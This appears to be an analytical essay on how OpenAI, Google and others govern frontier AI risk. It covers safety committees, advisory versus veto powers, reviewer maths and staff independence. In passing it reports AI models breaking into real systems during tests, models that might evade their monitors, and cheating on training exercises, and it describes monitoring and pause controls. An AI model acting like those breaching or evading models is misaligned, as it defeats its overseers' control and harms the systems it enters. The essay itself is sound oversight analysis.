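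OpenAI had also misjudged which work needed the most attention. It explained in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and on large training runs that used reinforcement learning, because it considered these the most dangerous. It had not monitored all the other work in which models could use tools.

Staff had an earlier chance to stop the test. On 27 June, a separate cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, and there is no sign that the decision went to a committee. It was a risky decision, although security teams receive many alerts that turn out to be harmless, and the importance of an alert is easier to see after a disaster.

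A committee that has to arrange a meeting cannot handle every alert, but it can help decide in advance when staff must stop work. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule. If its new monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On-call staff no longer need to prove that a test is dangerous before they stop it. OpenAI did not say whether its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) had approved the rule.

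Outside evaluators can sometimes correct a company's mistaken view of its own model, but they have less time than they used to. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) quoted an expert who said that evaluators once had about five weeks to test a model before launch and now sometimes have as little as five days. Testing tied to a launch would also miss a prototype like OpenAI's, which was never going to be launched.

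After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had also found evidence that its own models had broken into real-world systems during tests, according to Axios.

### Models that never launch

Pre-launch reviews protect people less well when a company keeps models for its own research that are more capable than its products, because a launch committee can then examine every product carefully without seeing the company's most dangerous model.

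An internal model can also have weaker protections than a public one, as in the test that led to the breach. Models in training or internal use may have access to sensitive systems and to researchers' tools and networks. OpenAI acknowledged in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as they become more capable.

The 2025 framework addresses some of these risks, but its requirements vary by area. For a model with High cybersecurity ability, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. For a model with High biological and chemical ability, the specific guidelines require safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. For a model with High ability in AI self-improvement, they require only security controls, even though such a model could have its greatest effect inside OpenAI by speeding up the company's research.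 At the Critical level, the framework requires safeguards during development in all three areas.

The later Frontier Governance Framework has a narrower scope for internal use. Its main procedure applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", with the internal cases limited to the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. That wording could cover an internal model that might evade its monitors, but possibly not one that might help a malicious employee make a weapon.

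OpenAI judged Astra against its Critical threshold almost four weeks before releasing it, which shows that a committee's rules can apply before a launch. But Astra was already headed for release, so staff had a reason to prepare for a formal review. The Hugging Face prototype was not headed for release, and OpenAI has published no threshold finding for it from before the test. The breach may also have made OpenAI more cautious about Astra, so the comparison is only suggestive.

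A launch is relatively easy to review because it has a date, a defined product, and a team that needs permission to proceed. Training has no natural stopping point for a review. The model keeps changing, so last week's test results may be out of date, and a large company may run many experiments at once. If the SAG had to approve each one, it would either slow research drastically or start approving cases without reading them.

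A committee could instead review a few important steps, such as the start of an unusually large training run, the first test of a model with its safeguards switched off, or the model's first use by ordinary employees. As with a launch, a team would have to stop and present its evidence at each step. The company could define these steps by something it can measure, such as computing power or internet access, to avoid relying on forecasts.

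Developers can also test models at regular intervals, as Google DeepMind planned in its first Frontier Safety Framework. Regular tests can catch a model that nobody expected to be dangerous, though a model may become dangerous between tests. The tests help a committee only if staff send it the results.

For everyday experiments, a committee could approve general conditions and let staff apply them. It might require a secure test environment for every model above a certain level of ability, and review only the exceptions. One decision could then cover thousands of experiments. But staff would still have to judge each model's ability correctly, and a mistake of this kind left OpenAI's prototype unmonitored.

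OpenAI's November 2026 article on managing frontier risk lists other protections for models that have not launched, including sandboxes during research and close monitoring during internal deployment. Unlike a committee, automatic controls can work continuously. But a monitor can only stop a dangerous action during an experiment, while a committee could ask whether the company should run the experiment.

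## Advice, approval and veto

When a case reaches a safety committee in time, the committee's influence depends on its powers. A company can give reviewers three kinds of power over a decision:

- **To advise.** The reviewers give an opinion, and the decision-maker can act against it or without it.
- **To approve.** Nothing proceeds until the reviewers say yes.
- **To veto.** A single no stops the project, but it can proceed without a yes.

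Reviewers can block a release with either an approval power or a veto, but the two powers differ when the reviewers have not yet answered. Suppose a company plans to release a model on Friday, and on Thursday night its reviewers are still reading the evidence. The release has to wait if it needs their approval, but if they have only a veto, the company can go ahead unless one of them objects in time.

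| Power | If the reviewers say yes | If a reviewer says no | If nobody has answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | The decision-maker chooses | The decision-maker chooses | The decision-maker chooses |
| Approve | The project can proceed | The project stops, if the group's rules let one member block it | The project waits |
| Veto | The project can proceed | The project stops | The project can proceed |

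A committee that approves projects also needs a rule for making decisions. If nine members decide by majority vote, four can object without stopping a project, but if all nine must sign, each effectively has a veto.

### Which bodies hold which power

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises on releases, but leadership makes the final decision. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the SAG's recommendations as "ranging from approving deployment to requesting further evaluation or stronger protections", which can make the group sound more powerful than it is.

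OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has firmer powers before a launch decision than during it. It approves threat models and decides whether the Preparedness Framework covers a doubtful case. These powers can affect a release months later. For example, if the SAG refused to approve a threat model that ignored attacks on hospitals, staff might have to add tests for that danger before anyone proposed a launch.

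Google describes its Launch Review forum as having the power to approve. That power would be weaker if a senior executive could overrule the forum, and Google does not appear to have said whether one can.

| Reviewers | Decision | Power |
|---|---|---|
| SAG | Whether to release a model | Advise |
| SAG | Which threat models to use | Approve |
| SAG | Whether the framework covers a doubtful case | Decide |
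| Launch Review forum | Whether to release a model | Approve, according to Google |
| Senior leaders reviewing OpenAI's training runs | Whether a frontier run can start or continue | Veto, held by each reviewer |

### The no-filibuster clause

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework states that leadership can make decisions without the participation of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), so "the SAG does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". In the United States Senate, a minority can filibuster by refusing to end debate, which delays a vote.

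The clause weakens the SAG's option of asking for more evidence about a model's safeguards, because such a request delays a release only for as long as leadership is willing to wait. Leadership could also decide before the group had discussed the case. That would fit badly with the rest of the framework, which requires staff to send the SAG a Capabilities Report on every covered model before deployment. But the clause is not limited to emergencies, and it doesn't require leadership to record why it acted alone or to consult the SAG afterwards.

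It may even limit the SAG's firmer powers. The framework gives leadership "all final decisions", which could include a dispute over a threat model.

One argument for the clause is that it allows quick decisions. The finding that Astra might be Critical came suddenly, and a chief executive who had to wait for a committee meeting before restricting such a model could lose time. Delaying a release can also be harmful, for example when an update closes a loophole in a model's refusals.

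The clause also makes responsibility clearer. Leadership accepts any residual risk, decides whether to deploy, and provides the resources to carry out the framework. Whoever judges the safeguards good enough could therefore also fund better ones. If the SAG could block a release and a model it approved later caused harm, the chief executive might blame the group for approving it, and the group might blame the chief executive for pressing it to agree.

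The main argument against the clause is that leadership can ignore a warning with few consequences. Employees can ask for a summary of the SAG's recommendation, but the framework does not require leadership to answer the group's objections in writing. If leadership decides before the SAG makes a recommendation, there is nothing to summarize.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reported that two employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face breach, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The warnings came from individual employees, so they are not evidence of how leadership treats the SAG, but executives were as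 free to disregard them as they are to disregard the SAG's advice.

The need for speed justifies only part of the clause that lets OpenAI's leadership act without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). A chief executive may need to stop a model immediately but will rarely need to release one that urgently. OpenAI could let leadership halt work at any time but require it to wait for the SAG's recommendation, which would remain non-binding, before a release. To prevent the group from delaying a release indefinitely, OpenAI could set a deadline, after which leadership could proceed if it recorded its reasons.

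### Proposals for a safety veto

Critics asked for a stronger check soon after OpenAI published the first version of the framework in December 2023. The blogger Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the document but objected that it treated decisions to proceed and to halt the same way. He wanted the Preparedness team, the SAG, leadership and the board all to agree before a risky deployment or continued development past a checkpoint. Each would also have a "big red button" to stop work in an emergency until the others had considered the matter.

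Zvi expected the groups to veto only the most serious mistakes and to leave reasonable decisions to leadership, even when they disagreed. That restraint would depend on the people involved, since a written rule can't easily separate a reasonable risk from an unacceptable one.

Zvi's example was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after its launch in 1986, killing seven astronauts. Engineers had advised against launching in the cold but had no veto, and Zvi argued that one would have prevented the disaster. The case also shows that it matters who holds the veto. The engineers worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. When NASA asked the company for its recommendation, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and supported the launch. Those managers would have controlled any veto given to the company, so NASA would have had to give it to the engineers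 to change the outcome.

The forum post *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* proposed a narrower change, giving vetoes to the SAG's chair and the head of the Preparedness team. It argued that if either of these specialists saw an unacceptably high chance of catastrophe, that would be a good reason not to develop or deploy a model, even if the chief executive believed it was safe.

A reader replied that a veto would change who got the job. A company might appoint an independent and cautious expert as an adviser, but choose someone more compliant if the post came with the power to stop a launch. An adviser who noticed 80% of dangerous models and persuaded the chief executive to stop three-quarters of those would prevent 60% of the dangerous releases. A reviewer with a veto who noticed only half of the dangerous models could prevent at most 50%.

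This objection is strongest when the chief executive appoints the reviewer, as with the SAG. OpenAI kept the SAG as an advisory body when it rewrote the framework in 2025, but its later guidelines for training models include vetoes.

### The guidelines of 28 September 2026

OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases for training apply to frontier runs that use reinforcement learning. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, described a review with four steps:

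1. The team responsible for the run prepares a safety case.
2. Another team member writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk.
3. The training team responds to the dissenting report.
4. Senior leaders review the safety case, and each of them can veto the run. They include the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety, and the chief scientist.

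The safety case has to cover three kinds of protection. The first is training that makes misaligned behaviour less likely. Staff should look for exercises in which a model could earn a high score by cheating, and track whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The second is containment, which includes securing the sandbox where the model runs and the research systems around it. The third is record-keeping. OpenAI wants tamper-proof records of what its models do during training, tests and internal use, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

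If nobody acknowledges a high-priority monitoring alert within a set time, the affected training run should pause automatically. Staff also need a plan for pausing every affected run if they discover something that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw.

The dissenting report could correct a weakness of ordinary reviews, where most of the evidence is written by people who want the project to go ahead. It also makes criticism part of someone's job, so no employee has to volunteer to object. Its value will depend on who writes it. A close colleague of the training team would know the details but might share the team's assumptions, while an outsider would be more detached but could miss technical problems.

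凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, also reported that OpenAI wants the senior leaders in charge of a training run to answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and wants this responsibility to count in their performance reviews. The rule gives these leaders a reason to take safety seriously, but they can include the head of research or a research vice president, who may also be one of the reviewers and so could hold a veto while reviewing their own project.

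The new procedure would cover some decisions that previously had no clear reviewer. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out that employees had decided how quickly to resume training and testing the models involved in the Hugging Face breach after only a partial fix. Under the guidelines, senior leaders would review a safety case before such training continued. But the breach happened during a test, and a veto over training might not stop a dangerous test of an already trained model.

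OpenAI has only partly put the guidelines into practice. In September, it called them initial guidelines and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. Both Chinese articles reported that the company had begun using them internally and expected them to change. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published a completed safety case or reported that anyone had used a veto. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI had announced a pause in training its latest models earlier the same day, but did not connect the pause to a reviewer's veto.

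Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had co-led its safety cases programme, according to Korbak and colleagues. If the dismissals have made other staff afraid to speak, as the three claimed, people who write dissenting reports may soften their criticisms.

### What three vetoes would catch

A veto makes it easier to stop both dangerous and safe projects. To see how large the two effects can be, suppose three people review a training run. Each has a 60% chance of objecting if the run is unsafe and a 10% chance of wrongly objecting if it is safe, and their errors are independent.

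If one objection is enough to stop a run, an unsafe run goes ahead only when all three reviewers miss the danger. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so the vetoes stop 93.6% of unsafe runs. All three reviewers let a safe run go ahead 72.9% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the vetoes also stop 27.1% of safe runs.

Under a majority rule, at least two people have to object. For an unsafe run, the chance that exactly two object is 43.2% (3 × 0.6² × 0.4) and the chance that all three object is 21.6% (0.6³), for a total of 64.8%. The same calculation for a safe run gives 2.8%.

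These results assume that the reviewers are independent. If they always reach the same conclusion, three people are no better than one, and both rules stop 60% of unsafe runs and 10% of safe ones. A more realistic group might fall in between, so the table includes a case in which the reviewers adopt a shared view half the time and judge independently the other half.

| Reviewers | Rule | Unsafe runs stopped | Safe runs wrongly stopped |
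|---|---|---|---|
| Always independent | One objection | 93.6% | 27.1% |
| Always independent | Majority | 64.8% | 2.8% |
| Independent half of the time | One objection | 76.8% | 18.6% |
| Independent half of the time | Majority | 62.4% | 6.4% |
| Always agree | Either | 60% | 10% |

To choose between the rules, a company has to compare the harm from an unsafe run with the harm from stopping a safe one. If 10 out of 100 proposed runs are unsafe and the reviewers are independent, individual vetoes would stop about 3 more unsafe runs than a majority vote would, but also about 22 more safe ones. The vetoes would be worth having if missing an unsafe run were more than about 7.6 times as bad as stopping a safe one. If only 1 run in 100 were unsafe, it would have to be more than about 84 times as bad.

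Vetoes look attractive even at that higher figure when the possible harm is severe and a false alarm adds a few days of testing. They look worse if most of the dangers are minor or each false alarm ends a valuable project. OpenAI could also use individual vetoes for the riskiest runs and a majority vote for the rest.

If three reviewers each hold a veto, each might be less careful because they expect the others to notice any problem. The effect would have to be large to cancel the benefit of the extra reviewers. If each person's chance of catching an unsafe run fell from 60% to 40%, three independent vetoes would still stop 78.4% of unsafe runs. Each person's chance would have to fall to about 26% before the three caught no more unsafe runs than one careful reviewer.

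Repeated submissions are a more serious problem. If a team keeps submitting the same unsafe run and the reviewers judge it afresh each time, the chance that they approve it at least once rises from 6.4% after one attempt to about 28% after five. A company can reduce this danger by requiring the team to fix the problem that led to the veto before resubmitting.

OpenAI's reviewers are unlikely to be fully independent. They work from the same safety case, so a misleading test result could fool them all. The dissenting report may help by giving them evidence that the training team overlooked. The reviewers' positions in the company could also lead them to agree. A newsletter article, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, reported that OpenAI had placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer. If Glaese and the head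 of safety reviewed the same run, one veto-holder might report to the other.

Nobody has published error rates for OpenAI's reviewers. The 60% and 10% figures are invented, and real reviewers would probably find some dangers much easier to recognise than others.

### Can advice alone change a decision?

Microsoft's Aether Committee, the internal committee in Schuett and colleagues' comparison of ethics boards, apparently influenced decisions by giving advice. GeekWire reported in April 2018 that Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher who helped lead the committee, had said that Microsoft gave up significant sales because of its recommendations. In other cases, Microsoft accepted the customer but restricted how the customer could use the technology.

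If Horvitz was right, an advisory committee can persuade a company to give up revenue. But he helped lead the committee whose success he described, and he did not identify the customers or the value of the sales. Microsoft might have refused some of those customers anyway. Turning down a customer may also be easier than delaying a flagship model that much of the company's business depends on.

More money was at stake in the case of Astra, although the SAG's part in it is less clear. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI's response to the model's risks might put the company on a different release schedule from its rival Anthropic while both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

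OpenAI therefore accepted a possible commercial disadvantage even though no known veto forced it to. But leadership may already have been persuaded by the evidence of danger before the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) made any recommendation.

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers a new medicine, it can ask a committee of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA does not have to follow the vote. Daval and colleagues (2023) studied drug committees from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency's action matched the vote 88% of the time. The FDA approved new drugs after 97% of favourable votes and declined to approve them after 67% of unfavourable ones.

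An earlier study by Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) covered 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA departed from its committees' recommendations 22% of the time. In about three-quarters of those cases, the agency was more restrictive than the committee. Both studies found that the FDA usually followed its advisers' recommendations, but their figures are not directly comparable because they cover different years and count departures differently.

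Agreement between the FDA and an advisory committee does not prove that the committee influenced the decision, however. Both see much of the same evidence and may reach the same conclusion separately. If each favoured 75% of drugs, chosen independently at random, they would still agree 62.5% of the time, because both would say yes in 56.25% of cases and no in 6.25%. To measure the committee's influence, researchers would need to know what the agency had planned to do before the vote.

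OpenAI also differs from the FDA in ways that probably make advice easier to ignore. FDA committees usually meet in public, so doctors, patients and journalists can see when the agency disagrees with a vote. OpenAI does not promise to publish the SAG's recommendations. The FDA's advisers come from outside the agency, while the SAG's members work for the company they advise. The FDA earns no profit from the drugs it approves, whereas OpenAI's leaders make decisions about their own company's products.

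OpenAI could publish how often its leadership rejects the SAG's advice, and this would reveal nothing about any particular model. The figure would need careful interpretation, because a rejection rate of zero could mean that leadership takes the SAG seriously or that the SAG recommends only what it expects leadership to accept.

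## Independence from the executives under review

The executives who want to release a model often have some control over the committee that reviews it. They may choose its members, set their pay, supply its evidence and decide who hears its conclusions. A committee can depend on them in some of these ways and not in others, so it helps to separate four kinds of independence:

- **Appointment.** Someone other than the executives under review chooses, reappoints and removes the members.
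- **Reporting line.** The people who decide the members' pay and promotion have no stake in the project.
- **Information.** The members can get evidence without relying on the people whose work they are judging.
- **Voice.** The members can take an objection to someone with the power to act on it, without fear of punishment.

Independence from executives and detailed knowledge of the company's systems often conflict. A professor from another institution does not work for the company's managers but may see only the slides they prepare. An engineer who built a model's monitoring system knows where it fails but may report to the manager who promised the launch date.

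| | Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Google DeepMind's two councils | Safety and Security Committee (SSC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | OpenAI's chief executive or a designee chooses members | Not published | Members are directors of OpenAI's nonprofit |
| Reporting line | Members work for OpenAI | Known leaders work for Google DeepMind | Members have no manager at OpenAI |
| Information | Receives staff reports and can ask for more | The RSC has read assessments that developers helped write, plus separate test results | Relies on briefings and can demand reports from leadership |
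| Voice | Sends recommendations to leadership | Advise project teams | Can order safeguards or halt a release |

### Can a committee check the person who chose it?

A common objection to a committee like the SAG is that the chief executive picks its members, so it cannot check the chief executive. The argument has four premises:

1. The chief executive controls who sits on the committee.
2. People avoid opposing someone who controls their position.
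3. To check a chief executive, a committee has to oppose them.
4. If the committee fails to do this, nobody else will.

The SAG's appointment rules support the first premise, but few people understand both a frontier model and its safeguards, which limits the chief executive's choice. A chief executive who wants to avoid a disaster also has little reason to appoint inexperienced people who will simply agree. One who doesn't want a thorough review, however, could leave out the most persistent critics and still appoint a well-qualified group.

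The second premise is plausible as a tendency, but people do oppose those who appointed them. US federal judges regularly rule against the presidents who chose them. Safety researchers can also find work elsewhere. CIO Dive reported that Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, publicly criticised the company when he left in May 2024 and joined its rival Anthropic the same month. Neither comparison fits the SAG very well, because federal judges serve for life while SAG members serve for a year at a time, and Leike spoke out after deciding to leave.

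The third premise is the weakest. Many bad decisions happen because an executive doesn't know about a problem, and a committee can prevent those by passing on what it knows. Insiders have an advantage here because they have better access to information. Suppose 100 launches each have a serious flaw. An outside reviewer notices 40 of the flaws and reports them all, while an inside committee notices 80 but stays quiet about 40% of them, so it still reports 48. But better access does not help if the chief executive already knows about a flaw and wants to launch anyway.

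OpenAI can answer the fourth premise by pointing to its board, which can overrule the chief executive. But the directors can only settle a dispute they know about. Under the 2023 version of the Preparedness Framework, the board received monthly reports from the safety staff. Under the 2025 version, the SAG sends its recommendations to leadership, and the SSC can demand reports from leadership. If leadership rejected a warning from the SAG and did not mention it, the directors might not know what to ask for. Helen Toner's accusation that Altman gave directors inaccurate information about safety processes, though disputed, concerns this same weakness.

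The SAG can correct mistakes that the chief executive would want to hear about, so the objection that such a committee "cannot" check the chief executive is too strong. The SAG offers much less protection against a risk the chief executive has knowingly decided to take, and OpenAI depends on the SSC for that protection.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the SSC in May 2024, shortly after Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever left. The committee's first task was to spend 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safeguards and then advise the full board. According to CIO Dive, Altman was initially one of the four directors who led it, and its other members included the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, alignment science and security. Several members would therefore have been judging their own work.

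In September 2024, after that review, the committee recommended changes to its own structure. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone, and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman, The Decoder reported. Altman left the committee, and an OpenAI spokesperson declined to tell Obsolete why.

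The new SSC was more independent in its appointments and reporting lines, but it no longer had members who worked on OpenAI's models every day. It would rely on senior management to brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. The 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the committee review leadership's decisions and require information from leadership. If necessary, the board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action.

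The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan, and OpenAI made several commitments in return for their agreement not to oppose it. Those concerning safety, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), include the following:

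- The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit.
- It can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it.
- Its chair cannot be a director of the company, but can observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the safety information that the company's directors get.
- When the company's directors make decisions about safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
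- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the SSC's chair, must not sit on the company's board.

Under the second commitment, the SSC does not have to show that anyone broke the Preparedness Framework. It could have stopped Astra's release even though leadership had found the model's protections sufficient.

Descriptions of this power differ. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called it "approval rights over safety and security decisions". Delaware's summary describes something closer to a veto, because it mentions no duty to wait for the committee's agreement before a release. Kolter described a weaker power, telling the Associated Press that the committee can "request delays of model releases" until OpenAI meets certain conditions (O'Brien, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, 2025). He also said that the agreements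 largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

The two boards are less separate than their formal structure suggests. When the restructuring took effect, they had the same members except for Kolter, so the SSC's other three members also helped to run the business. Two later appointees, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Directors who serve on both learn more about the company's plans, but the rule that they consider only the mission requires them to set aside its commercial interests whenever a safety question comes up. Outsiders would find it hard to prove that a director had not done so.

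In September 2026, the nonprofit's board and the SSC gained a more independent member, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published six days after Astra's release, Christiano (2026) warned of a meaningful risk that people would irreversibly lose control of AI "in the very near term". Christiano did not think that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Choosing someone with these views suggests that the board wanted more than reassurance. Christiano did not mention a seat on the company's board, so the appointment may also have given the nonprofit its second separate director before the October 2026 deadline.

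The SSC may still lack its own staff, and OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it has any. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Kolter also runs a university department. With its own staff, the committee could test leadership's claims instead of relying on leadership's briefings. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

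### Has the SSC ever stopped a release?

There is no public record of the SSC halting a release or of the board reversing a safety decision under the Preparedness Framework. When O'Brien asked whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, Kolter declined to answer, citing the confidentiality of the committee's proceedings.

The August 2026 pause in work on OpenAI's Astra model is the most likely case of directors pressuring leadership to slow development. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called it possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns. But OpenAI did not say who ordered the pause, and leadership could have done so without pressure from the directors.

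The lack of a public record of interventions is only weak evidence that the SSC is passive. The committee might have used its power in private, or leadership might have changed its plans without a formal order, either after a difficult question from Kolter or because it expected the committee to intervene. However, a committee that never objected to anything would leave the same public record. A yearly count of the SSC's interventions would help outsiders distinguish between these possibilities.

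In November 2023, before its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) existed, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. The episode shows that directors can act against a chief executive, but that their legal power may not be enough if employees and investors oppose them. An order to delay one model would require far less of employees and investors than the dismissal did, so it might be easier to enforce.

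### Google moves its responsibility team

In late August 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was changing the reporting line of an AI responsibility team of about 90 people, moving it from Google DeepMind to the company's global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically, according to Drecksler's (2026) summary of the Journal's report, *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team*.

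Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. DIGITIMES also reported a concern that the team would be less able to identify cybersecurity threats in new models. Some employees asked to transfer to research groups staying in Google DeepMind, but the company turned them down. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

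Google's own earlier reasoning supports the staff's objection about information. In April 2024, the company moved other responsible AI teams in the opposite direction, from its research division into Google DeepMind. Google said in *Building for our AI future* that this would put them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". If closeness helped in 2024, Google needs to explain how the team will keep its access from further away. Formal rights to see unfinished models and test results could replace some of the access employees get by working alongside developers, but Google has not announced any such rights.

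The effect of the team's new reporting line is less clear. Moving the team out of Google DeepMind could make it more independent, because its pay and promotions no longer depend on the executives responsible for launching Gemini. But its new managers have their own interests, since a finding that Gemini could help someone build a weapon might embarrass colleagues who were telling legislators that Google's models were safe.

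Google's employees had raised this concern before, when the company moved the team that reviewed projects against its AI Principles into the compliance unit of global affairs in 2022. Some members feared that their work would shift from preventing harm to consumers towards protecting Google, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Google said the move was meant to centralise governance across its products. At Google DeepMind, vice president Tom Lue oversaw the legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams, according to *Tom Lue*, a short biography from Stanford University. Some of the laboratory's safety staff may therefore have shared an executive with its policy staff even before the transfer.

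Google has not reported that the team's move to global affairs affected the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC), but it could have done so through Helen King, whom Google DeepMind lists as the council's co-chair. If King moved with the team, one of the leaders of the council that reviews the laboratory's projects now works for global affairs. If King stayed, the RSC may be further from the staff who helped prepare its evidence.

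The transfer was also part of a larger shift of control. Three Google DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California and that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. A council inside the laboratory has less influence if people elsewhere make the important decisions, no matter who its members report to.

### The dismissed researchers' letter

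The dispute over the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the beginning of October 2026 concerns whether such researchers can speak independently. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. On 8 October they and the third researcher, Jasmine Wang, published a letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, saying they had chosen these bodies because they are responsible for overseeing safety. OpenAI does not appear to have published a description of the Mission Advisory Council or its powers.

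Korbak and colleagues did not ask for their jobs back. They made three requests:

1. OpenAI should keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and should not use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR.
2. It should preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further.
3. It should publicly reaffirm that employees can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and explain clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations.

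OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies". OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, or disclose the specific violations.

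The researchers dispute this. Korbak said that OpenAI verbally cited the way Korbak had communicated with METR. Wang said that the company cited Wang's access to an executive's email. According to the letter, the executive had granted this access for recruiting, the IT department failed to remove it when Wang asked, and Wang accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. The three wrote that Balesni had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They also denied leaking information about the monitoring of Astra to the press.

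A company that holds dangerous models needs rules about confidential information, and safety researchers can break those rules. The public evidence is not enough to tell whether these three did. But even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, other employees may become more cautious because they don't know which conduct led to the dismissals. The three wrote that policies for the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time". If that is true, other people who worked on it can't easily tell whether they took similar risks.

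According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had earlier signed a public petition called Pacing the Frontier. But signing with hundreds of colleagues is safer than objecting alone, and a committee needs to hear from the one or two people who know about a particular flaw.

None of the three bodies appears to have answered the letter publicly. Responding would have been awkward for the SAG because it oversees compliance with the Preparedness Framework together with the head of safety, who Korbak said had attended the meeting about his dismissal. The SSC was better placed because it could ask leadership for the investigation's findings, and its members could ask their own colleagues about the claim concerning board members. It may have done so privately.

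OpenAI has partly met the first request. On 16 November, it announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Altman had promised in September, before the dismissals, that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access", so the letter may not have caused the decision. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported complaints that the access fell well short of this promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list.

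That last rule limits the programme's value as an independent channel. An employee who doubted the evidence the SAG had received could not discuss it with Apollo's assessors in confidence. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### The three lines model

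Banks and other large companies often use the three lines model to keep people from judging their own work. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, published the current version in 2020. It divides responsibility for risk among three groups:

- **The first line** owns the risk. At an AI developer, this includes the researchers who train a model and the managers who launch it.
- **The second line** oversees the first. It sets rules, gives expert advice and challenges decisions that seem too risky.
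- **The third line** audits both. Internal auditors check whether the other two groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board.

Suppose a company requires a biological risk test before each release. The first line runs the test and fixes any problems. The second line decides what the test should cover and whether the result is good enough. The auditors in the third line pick several past releases and check whether the tests took place on time and whether the second line ever accepted a result that its own rules should have excluded. They do not have to decide whether a particular model is safe.

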